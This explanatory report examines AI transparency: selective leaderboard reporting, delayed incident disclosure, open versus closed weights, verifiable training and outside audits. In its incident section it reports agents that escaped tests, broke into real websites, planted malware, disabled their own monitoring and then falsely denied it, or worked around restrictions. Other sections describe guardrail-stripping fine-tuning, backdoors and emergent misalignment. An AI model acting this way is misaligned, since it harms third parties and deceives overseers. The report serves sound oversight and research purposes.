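Singh and colleagues found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Publishing only the best result raises a company's score even if all the versions are equally good. If chance typically moves a version's rating up or down by about ten points, the luckiest of 27 identical versions will appear about 20 points better than it is.

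The arrangement also gave large companies more data to train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data from the Arena and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In their experiments, training on such data more than doubled a model's win rate on a related test, though a language model rather than people judged that test.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed several of the figures, including those on open models. It replied that any developer could test models before release, that it had announced this policy publicly, and that the leaderboard lists only models the public can use. The first two points are reasonable, because trying several versions and keeping the best is an ordinary way to develop a product. Votes after release also correct for luck over time. But readers cannot tell how much luck to allow for unless they know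 how many versions a company tried.

The third point fits badly with what happened to Llama 4. In April 2025, a version that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place in the Arena, but Meta did not release that version's weights. The downloadable version ranked far lower when LMArena added it.

Publishing its models' weights did not prevent Meta from reporting results selectively, but it made the problem easier to discover, because people could run the released model and see that it behaved differently from the one on the leaderboard. If a company did the same with a closed model, outsiders would have no copy to compare. Several of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta, but that does not change the count of 27.

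### How long companies take to report incidents

Companies also know about failures that nobody outside could detect. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to publish accounts of agents that had taken actions they should not have. In July, according to InternetUA, several OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes further cases that OpenAI and Britain's AI safety institute made public in early August. In one, an agent faked identities to plant malicious software, and in another, an agent broke into a real website.

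By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In one of the most serious, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

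On 20 October, OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company had no satisfying explanation.

Anthropic published a similar account on 9 October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and work inside the company, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. It had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report this, a delay the police also called unacceptable. Anthropic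 judged the overall impact to be minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

These reports are among the best arguments for closed development. The companies had logs of what their agents did, staff who could investigate, and the power to cut off access. If an agent built on a downloaded model sent a false tip to the police, its user might never notice, and nobody would have a duty to publish the incident. So the lack of similar reports about open-weight models is not evidence that they behave better.

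However, the reports are of little use for comparing companies. Each company decides what counts as an incident and how hard to look for one, so a careful company may report more cases than a careless one. For the reason Pan and colleagues gave, no one can calculate a failure rate from the 19 cases either, because no company in the Transparency Index published detailed usage figures.

### Are the reasons for secrecy good enough?

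Companies have real reasons to disclose little. They are reluctant to describe their large investments in chips and data, which are part of their advantage over competitors. Copyright holders are suing several developers, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in one such case. These lawsuits discourage developers from listing what is in their training data. Someone harmed by a model could also use a published account of its risks in a lawsuit against the company, and publishing details of security measures could help thieves.

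Wan and colleagues doubt that these pressures explain most of the secrecy, because companies that face them disclose very different amounts. IBM received all 34 points for describing what went into its model, while Mistral received none. Security is a weaker reason for secrecy than it seems, since eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their weights from theft.

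The comparison with IBM is not entirely fair. Its Granite model cost $10 million to build, and competitors at the frontier would gain little by copying it. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about the models thought to have used the most computing power. Disclosure probably hurts OpenAI or Google more than it hurts IBM. OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Anthropic and Meta all finished in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that large companies want to avoid last place but gain nothing from coming first.

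Companies have a much stronger case for keeping their training data and methods secret than for withholding basic facts about how they tested a model. A company could search its training data for test questions and publish only the percentage of them it found. That number would not reveal which books the company had copied or how it trained the model, but readers could use it to judge how far to trust the model's test scores. Disclosing how many versions the company tried before choosing one for a leaderboard would be just as harmless.

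A similar distinction applies to delays in reporting incidents. A company may have to keep a security flaw secret from the public until somebody fixes it, but that doesn't justify withholding it from the organisation whose system an agent has broken into, which needs the information to protect itself.

Wan and colleagues do not expect the market to make companies more open about training data, computing power or how their models are used. Customers can see a benchmark score but not what a company left out, so a company that discloses more may only make itself look worse. California and the European Union have passed laws that require some transparency about the risks of the most advanced models. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored only slightly higher in the index than those that did not, mostly because they disclosed more about things like their rules for users.

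## Does publishing a model make it more trustworthy?

People who favour fully open models often compare them with open-source software, but Zingg and colleagues argue that the comparison mostly fails and that publishing a model can also help people misuse it. When developers publish a program's source code, strangers can read it and report faults, and anyone can check that the program on their computer came from that code. If the same were true of language models, publishing the weights, data and training pipeline would give users good reason to rely on a model, even if they knew nothing about its maker.

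### The argument from open-source software

According to the "many eyes" principle, if enough independent people review a program, someone will spot each bug. Users can also check that the finished program matches its source code. People write source code, and a compiler turns it into the file that a computer runs. With a reproducible build, anyone can repeat this step under the same conditions and compare their file with the developer's bit by bit. A developer who hid spying software in the file but left it out of the source code would probably get caught.

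The argument has limits even for software, because publishing code doesn't ensure that anyone will review it. Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years before researchers found it in 2014. Zingg and colleagues also cite a comparison of open and closed programs that found no significant difference in the number or severity of their flaws.

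### Four differences between a model and a program

For a language model, the closest equivalent to recompiling the code is retraining the model, which costs millions of dollars even for Olmo 3 Think. Retraining would still not produce the same weights, because the rounding differences that can change a model's answers also build up over a long training run. Anyone comparing the two slightly different models would have no simple way to tell whether the difference came from rounding or from something the developer had left out of the published data.

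Faults in a model are also hard to repair. In ordinary software, a programmer can often fix a security flaw by changing a few lines, and an automatic updater sends the fix to every user. Further training can make a model stop showing a fault, but sometimes it only hides the fault better. Retraining from scratch is more certain but much more expensive. If the developer produces a better version, nothing notifies people who run the old one on their own computers, and those who have adapted the model may be unable to use the update.

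Another difference is who gets hurt. A flaw in a web browser mainly endangers the people who use that browser, so they have a reason to install the fix. If a model will help someone make a weapon, the victims may never have used the model. The person who wants the weapon has a reason to keep the faulty version, and the victims are no safer when other users update.

Finally, reviewers can't read a model as they read a program. Weights are numbers with no clear link to behaviour, and the training data is too large for anyone to inspect closely. A few planted documents can be enough to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Theorists have shown that some backdoors are undetectable even to someone who holds the weights. If a reviewer finds a planted document, the developer can plausibly say it was already on the internet when they collected the data.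 The difficulty of reading a model also makes it harder for an attacker to predict what planted text will do, as Zingg and colleagues acknowledge.

These differences matter most when a developer is dishonest. Openness has a better record of exposing mistakes and selective reporting than of exposing dishonesty. It allowed outsiders to find the ZebraLogic questions in Olmo 3's training data and to notice that Meta's two versions of Llama 4 differed. But a search could find the ZebraLogic questions because nobody had disguised them.

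Supporters of openness also argue that developers behave better when they know others can inspect their work. Zingg and colleagues reply that this depends on the chance of getting caught, which is low for a well-hidden backdoor, and that users may feel safer than they should. Both arguments seem right. Publishing everything is good evidence that a developer isn't trying to hide careless work, but much weaker evidence that it has hidden nothing on purpose.

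### What users must take on trust

Publishing a model does reduce what users have to take on trust, though by less than publishing a program does:

| | What users must trust | What users can check |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | The service provides the advertised model; the company trained it safely and hid nothing in it; updates will not change its behaviour | Its answers, its benchmark scores, and whether its answers resemble those of a known model |
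| Fully open model | The published data and pipeline really produced the weights; the data contains no hidden backdoor; any less open models used in development were sound | All of the above, plus the weights, the code, the data, and short stretches of repeated training |
| Open-source software | Enough people have reviewed the code; the build tools and borrowed components are sound | The code itself, whether it produces the program, and sometimes a mathematical proof of what the program does |

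The user of a fully open model can inspect far more than the user of a closed one, but publishing the parts doesn't show that they were used together. The published filtering code for Apertus, for example, doesn't show that the developers ran this version of it on this data to produce these weights.

### Can developers prove how they trained a model?

The simplest approach is a signed record. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes that developers list the data, code, settings and hardware behind a model, sign the list, and tie it to the exact model file with a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Anyone who downloads the file can then confirm that the list belongs to it. The signature shows who signed the list and that nobody has altered it since, but a dishonest developer can sign a false list.

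A stronger approach is to make the training repeatable. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the company Gensyn trained so that anyone can replay any step of its pre-training and get exactly the same numbers. Many machine-learning programs already have a setting that gives identical results on the same machine, but results can still differ on another kind of chip.

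The Gensyn team had to remove each cause of differing results. It fixed the order of additions. Some chips multiply and add in one operation and round once, while others round twice, so the team chose one method for all chips. Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, so the team made the other chips do the same. Different chips can også produce different random numbers from the same starting point, so the team calculated each random number from its position in the sequence. It also stopped the order of the training text from depending on how many machines are running.

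Someone with an ordinary computer can replay one step and compare it with the published record. Replaying the whole run on one machine would take too long, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check separate steps.

The protection this gives depends on how many steps people check. If volunteers replay a random 20% of the steps, they have a 20% chance of catching a developer who secretly added data in one step. If the developer tampered with ten steps, the volunteers have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of finding at least one. Because a few documents can be enough to create a backdoor, volunteers would need to replay nearly every step to rule one out.

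OPEN-1B has 1.6 billion weights, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 1,700 times as many. Zingg and colleagues consider the method effective for small models but too inefficient for the most advanced ones, partly because checkers need so much computing power.

Other researchers are trying to spare users from having to repeat the training. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer might use one to prove that it followed a stated training procedure. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes early prototypes, but *OVIG* (2026) notes that such proofs still require too much computation and are too difficult to use for the routine training of large models. In an older method, proof-of-learning, the developer records intermediate states so that others can replay selected updates. This needs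 less computation, but Zingg and colleagues judge it too fragile to rely on.

Zero-knowledge proofs could be most useful for companies that won't publish their data. *ZKPROV* (2025) shows how to prove that a model was trained on an approved dataset while keeping the contents confidential. In another system that the survey covers, a developer first commits to its data and weights, and auditors can later request calculations on them. In principle, an auditor could use this to count the benchmark questions in the training data. At present, this takes too much computation to be practical for leading models.

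Attested hardware is another option. Some processors have a protected area that even the computer's owner can't tamper with. When training starts there, the chip computes a hash of the training code and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The code then records hashes of the data it reads and the weights it produces. A user can check all these hashes against the published files.

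With attested hardware, the user has to trust the chip manufacturer instead of the developer, and also has to believe that nobody has broken the chip's protection. Researchers have shown that it works for small models and for fine-tuning. It may soon work for larger models, because the graphics chips used for training now have protected areas. Zingg and colleagues point out that the public can fully verify the resulting record only if the data, code and weights are all public. Openness would therefore be more useful to users once attested hardware can handle large models.

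How much a developer publishes affects other methods too. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a tamper-proof log of a training run. The log can reveal undeclared additions to the training data even if only the weights are open, but it can reveal omissions only if the training is fully open.

All these methods can help establish what the developer did, but not whether it was wise. If the published data contains a harmful document, a perfect replay of the training will reproduce its effect. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) similarly argues that proofs of training mean little without credible information about the data.

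### Published weights cannot be recalled

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can publish a warning or a better version, but every existing copy still works. The developer also can't limit how often people use the copies, monitor what they ask, or force them to keep a filter in place.

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can easily undo this training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that others had consistently defeated existing protections against such changes within a few hundred steps of further training. In a pilot benchmark described in *CTC Sentinel* (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point, open-weight models that people had modified to remove their guardrails had almost none left.

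Users can also remove a safeguard by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues trained models further on harmless text, one of the best existing protections quickly stopped working. A firm that adapts a model to its own documents could unknowingly weaken the model's safeguards in the same way.

Releasing one model can affect others, because attacks developed on an open-weight model sometimes work on closed ones. Publishing the data and pipeline adds smaller risks. For example, people who know how a developer filters its training data may get harmful text past the filter more easily.

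People are already misusing capable models. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers had combined automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited old weaknesses, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

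The finding concerns closed models as well as open ones, because attackers bought access to closed models through resellers, much as researchers had done through shadow APIs. But a company can trace and close a reseller's accounts, while it can't cut off access to a downloaded model. Without a count of how many attackers used each route, the finding can't show how much the open models added.

### Auditing and independence

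Defenders of openness reply that it helps people fix models as well as attack them. Much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of language models comes from work on open-weight models, and companies have used that work to protect closed ones. With a fully open model, a regulator can check whether the developers removed hazardous material, and after an incident, investigators can look for the dataset or code responsible.

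These audits are limited because a regulator has no proof that the pipeline produced the weights, and might approve a filter that the developers never used. The European Union's AI Act also relaxes some obligations for models under an open-source licence. Zingg and colleagues warn that this incentive to publish may leave open models with less official checking.

The argument that publishing a model makes its users less dependent on the provider is stronger. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, customers lost access to it for more than two weeks. No provider can switch off a model that a hospital has downloaded and runs on its own machines. The hospital can also be sure that its doctors are using the same model it tested.

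The hospital can keep its current model indefinitely, but it still depends on someone else for a better one. A country that relies on published models is in the same position unless it has the chips, data centres and expertise to train its own. Having the training data and pipeline makes training easier, but the country still needs the computers to do it.

### How much risk does a release add?

Another reply is that a model's risks should count against publishing it only if the model lets people do harm they couldn't already do. If a library book or a search engine gives the same dangerous information, withholding the weights protects nobody. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and others called this added risk the "marginal risk" of open models. They concluded that research at the time was too thin to show how large it was for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological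 weapons.

The British finding partly fits this argument, since the attackers' tools gave them no new kind of capability. But making attacks faster or cheaper can also add marginal risk. An organisation that left a key exposed for years without harm may now lose its data because an automated attacker can find the key within minutes.

The capabilities of open models have also changed a great deal since 2024. An evaluation cited in Lawfare found Moonshot's Kimi 2.5, released in January 2026, competitive with the leading closed models on structured security tasks, though worse at finding and exploiting flaws. In July, British and American government institutes tested its successor, Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 was far behind the best American models on offensive tasks but ahead of the earlier open-weight leader, and its safeguards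 did not stop it from helping.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro three months later. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 33.3% for K3. A July assessment of marginal risk would have been badly out of date by October.

Moonshot itself uses a version of the marginal-risk argument. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company does not want open weights to extend what AI can do in cyberattacks, and that it considers K3.1 Pro less capable at them than closed models that have been public for at least three months. The company adds that defenders benefit too, for example when checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

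A closed model may be better at hacking than an open one, but its provider can refuse requests, keep records and ban users. A weaker open model that never refuses may give an attacker more help, so comparing the two by ability alone is not enough to show which is more useful to an attacker.

The baseline also changes as other developers release models. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so K3.1 Pro's 81% was not a new record for open models. Its release therefore looks less risky than it would have if DeepSeek had published nothing. If each developer considers only the risk its own release adds, many small increases can add up to a large one that no single developer has to justify. The marginal-risk argument is sound for comparing two options at a given time, but it is a poor way to decide how capable open models should become.

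### Removing dangerous material before training

If people can remove a safeguard added at the end of training, developers could instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens of text, varying only how strictly they filtered the text.

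The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which was fewer than 10% of them. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded all the flagged documents. In another, they used a small language model to check some of them and kept the harmless ones, such as ordinary biology texts. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

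The researchers tested the models' knowledge with harmless multiple-choice questions on related biology. They found that always choosing the longest answer gave 46% accuracy, well above the 25% expected from guessing. So they also used a version that left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and another that didn't show the options.

The filtered models knew much less of the targeted biology and did about as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects. On the version of the test without answer options, they scored no better than chance. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge with 10,000 more training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training.

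Filtering training data does not stop a model from using a missing fact when someone supplies it, for instance through a search tool. Adding a second safeguard after training helped, but none of the defences withstood a combination of attacks. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with such a search tool could read the same documents, so the model may add little. The ability to use supplied facts is also useful in a closed product, whose provider could give sensitive documents only to users it trusts.

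*Deep Ignorance* is good evidence that filtering can remove factual knowledge in one field. The models were small, and the researchers stopped training once the models had enough of the targeted knowledge for the experiment. The researchers went further and tried to teach models false information about biology, but this failed and sometimes raised the models' scores on the dangerous topics.

Moonshot tried something similar with a much larger model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training. During development, the company noticed that the model was getting better at hacking, although nobody had set out to teach it. Maier reports that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general text used in mid-training and in the tasks used in reinforcement learning. For the public release, Moonshot removed the security material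 from both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. It also lowered the model's score from above DeepSeek's 85.7% to below it, as Moonshot's policy on open weights called for.

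There are two likely reasons it achieved less than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot started from a model that had already finished pre-training, so the model still had whatever it had learned then. Hacking also uses the same skills as ordinary programming, which a company that sells a programming model won't remove. It is easier to delete documents about a particular virus than to train a model that programs very well but is bad at finding security flaws.

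Publishing the comparison was still useful because it let readers see that Moonshot's safeguard had a modest effect. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering their training data, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

### What each published part establishes

Users who have a model's weights can check which model they are running. They can compare the file's hash with the developer's to detect a tampered copy, run a benchmark on the exact copy they plan to use, and keep that copy unchanged. They can also scan for backdoors with software that works in many cases but often misses harmful training that doesn't depend on a trigger. Users can learn little from the weights about where the model's behaviour came from.

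Publishing training data lets people search it for test questions, private information and copyrighted text. It also makes lawsuits easier, so some developers publish most of their data instead of all of it. Others publish only a list of web addresses, and the pages behind them can change or vanish. Part of the data often comes from another model whose training is secret. Apertus, for example, was trained partly on answers that other models wrote, and a language model helped to score them. Experiments have shown that a model can pick up traits from the model that produced its training text, so users of a fully open model may have to trust a closed one as well.

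The comparison with open-source software works best for the pipeline, because most of it is ordinary code. Reviewers can check the scripts that load a model for malicious instructions, which have turned up in some models on Hugging Face, and can check that nobody has arranged the training data in a suspicious order. Regulators can see which precautions the developers say they took.

Researchers who have a model's weights, data and training pipeline can repeat short parts of the training and check whether the results roughly agree. For an exact match they need a model like OPEN-1B, and users of the largest models still have to trust what the developer says about the training. Even with complete proof of how a model was trained, users would have to test it in the work they want it to do. It writes new text every time, and its answers can be false or harmful even if its developers were honest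 and its data was clean.

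## Can outsiders study a closed model without its release?

A company can let selected researchers do more with a closed model than ordinary customers can and end the arrangement later, whereas it cannot take back weights it has published. Such an arrangement is a form of structured access, which Toby Shevlane defined broadly as "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user" that prevents harmful use. Even an ordinary API fits this definition. It is harder to determine how much access researchers need beyond an API.

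### Six levels of access

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published research and interviewed AI researchers about the access their work required. They sorted this access into five categories: sampling (sending prompts and reading answers), fine-tuning, inspecting a model's internal workings, modifying those workings, and background information such as the training data. People who test closed products also want versions without safeguards and the company's own records.

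| Level of access | What it helps researchers find out | Who has it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | What the product does and how often it fails | Anyone with an account |
| Output probabilities | How likely the model considers different wordings | API customers of some companies, but only for tokens in the answer |
| Fine-tuning | How further training changes behaviour, and what abilities refusals hide | OpenAI's customers, with limits on data |
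| Versions without safeguards | What the model could do if its safeguards failed | Organisations the company selects |
| Internal states | Why the model behaves as it does | The company's own researchers |
| Company records | How the company built and tested the model, and whether its public claims are accurate | A few evaluators, by negotiation |

Bucknall and Trager found that limited access influenced which projects researchers took on. Some had given up studying behaviour that appears only in the most capable systems. Others could not explain their results because they did not know the model's architecture or how the company had trained it.

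Ordinary prompting was enough for most evaluations in 2023, though researchers preferred to fine-tune the model first. Explaining a model's behaviour required far more access, often including the ability to change its internal states. The researchers thought this work could become very valuable for judging safety, but disagreed about whether it would ever be dependable enough.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build a "research API". It would identify the exact model, keep old versions available, show output probabilities and allow fine-tuning. It would also offer families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size. This would do much to solve the versioning, credit assignment and information restriction problems.

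The 2023 interviews also suggested that prompting would not be enough to evaluate future models. METR's experience supports this, although METR first needed the developer's records rather than the view inside the model that Bucknall and Trager had expected evaluators to need. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks through an API, but did not have enough hard tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also had ten business days of API access with the model's reasoning visible.

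Visible reasoning is useful in its own right. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating. It also helped METR conclude that the model was probably not doing badly on purpose to appear less capable.

### What fine-tuning revealed about GPT-4o

Outsiders have made at least one important discovery with only partial access to a closed model. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In each example, a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

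The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or which historical figures it would invite to dinner. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Some praised Nazis or recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

To find the cause, the team trained another copy on secure code. They trained a third on the same insecure code, but with the user saying it was for a computer security class. Both copies gave almost no misaligned answers. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, which seems to have depended on the assistant giving it to someone who had not asked for it.

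The researchers selected the questions, so the 20% does not estimate how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use. They also found a weaker effect in an open-weight Qwen model, so it was not unique to GPT-4o. But the fine-tuning service returned only answers, so they could not see what the training had changed inside OpenAI's model.

OpenAI's own researchers could examine GPT-4o's internal states. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues compared those states before and after similar training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks internal states down into simpler features, here about 2.1 million. One feature that became more active after the training normally responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature in the original model produced misaligned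 answers, and weakening it in the retrained models reduced them. The team also brought the misaligned model's rate of misaligned answers down to 0% by training it on just 120 examples of secure code.

The outside researchers made the discovery and ran the controls, and OpenAI supplied an explanation. This worked well, but it depended on OpenAI choosing to investigate, and nobody outside the company can repeat its measurements on GPT-4o. Researchers using open-weight models did not have to wait for OpenAI. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues found a pattern in the internal states of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights that played a similar role. Removing it sharply reduced misaligned answers, even in copies trained on different data. OpenAI's access added evidence that this sort of explanation also holds for a leading commercial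 model.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In 2026, Anthropic gave METR what METR called unprecedented access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research and development. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

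*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

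Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it was very unsure of this figure. The published part of the case rests largely on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score:

| Estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
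|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark index, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark index, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The index alone does not establish that progress has doubled. An acceleration of 1.1 would be barely noticeable, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. METR settled on a figure near 2 partly because of evidence that the public cannot see.

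Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks that could slow the research. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where they depended on redacted evidence.

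Redactions had mattered less in METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5, in 2025. Sato, a METR employee, wrote that none of them affected the evaluation's conclusions or tone.

### Does confidential access produce public knowledge?

The public learned something from METR's assessment that it could not have learned from benchmark scores alone, but it has to take much of the assessment on trust. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure about them. Other readers might therefore reach a different conclusion from the same records.

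A committee of the British Parliament has asked Anthropic for the full report, including the redacted material. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that commercial sensitivity may justify not publishing the material but does not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence. This seems right, since Anthropic had already shown the material to one outside organisation without publishing it.

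The redacted report has still been useful. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued from the redacted report that Anthropic had apparently already met this threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

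The conclusion lost some of its qualifications as it spread. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes development as about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far it extends to other work.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (September 2026) discusses how to make outside evaluations useful now that leading companies have committed to giving evaluators access to their operations. Access does not ensure that the company provides the most relevant records or that the evaluator interprets them correctly, nor does it give other people a way to check. For instance, METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe. Anthropic dropped this part of the evaluation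 midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, and readers know this only because METR told them.

### An audit starts with a claim

METR has also audited Anthropic's published risk reports, and confidential access had a clearer benefit there. Because an audit checks claims already made, it is narrower than open research, which can start from any question, including one the company has not considered.

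METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Among other problems, the report drew on a staff survey with a small sample and broad questions, and relied heavily on non-public evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

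METR could compare the public version of the August report with a private one. According to Brinsa, the public version put the acceleration from AI at less than a factor of 2, while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

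No outsider could have found this difference from the public report, or from the weights of Anthropic's models even if they had been published. The audit required a specific claim from Anthropic and access to the company's own estimates.

Betley and colleagues came across the strange effect of training a model on insecure code while studying whether models can describe habits they have learned. An auditor checking OpenAI's statements about GPT-4o would have had little reason to try their experiment.

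### Sharing access without losing the model

Companies have reason to worry about what outsiders might take or leak. Even output probabilities can reveal part of a model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) used information from OpenAI's API to recover one complete layer of each of two small models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder.

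The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, ran three workshops on such risks in late 2025. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on the workshops and on individual consultations, which together involved 39 experts. It describes three levels of access. Black-box evaluators see only outputs, grey-box evaluators see some internal components, and white-box evaluators see everything, including the weights and training data.

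Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks, including theft of the model. An evaluator might also accidentally expose confidential material, lose a password to an attacker, or still have access after the project ends. Someone could tamper with the model or learn how to get past its safeguards. The researchers rate how serious each risk is for six types of access, from sending prompts to using the company's computers. They then match the risks with precautions and assign each precaution to the developer, the evaluator or both.

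Distinguishing degrees of access is more useful than treating access as all or nothing. A company that fears the theft of its weights can keep them on its own machines while outsiders run approved experiments, much as the National Deep Inference Fabric does with open-weight models. It can also give researchers only the access a project needs, for a limited time. The RUSI paper does not cover access for government regulators. Google supported the project and would have to grant some of the access the paper describes.

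### The gap between insiders and outsiders

By mid-2026, outside researchers had begun to worry that company employees were working with much stronger models than outsiders could use. A company may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, adds that companies can run their models with far more computing power than outsiders can afford.

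Delays in access matter more as progress speeds up. If METR's central estimate is right, a three-month delay now puts outsiders about as far behind as a six-month delay did before.

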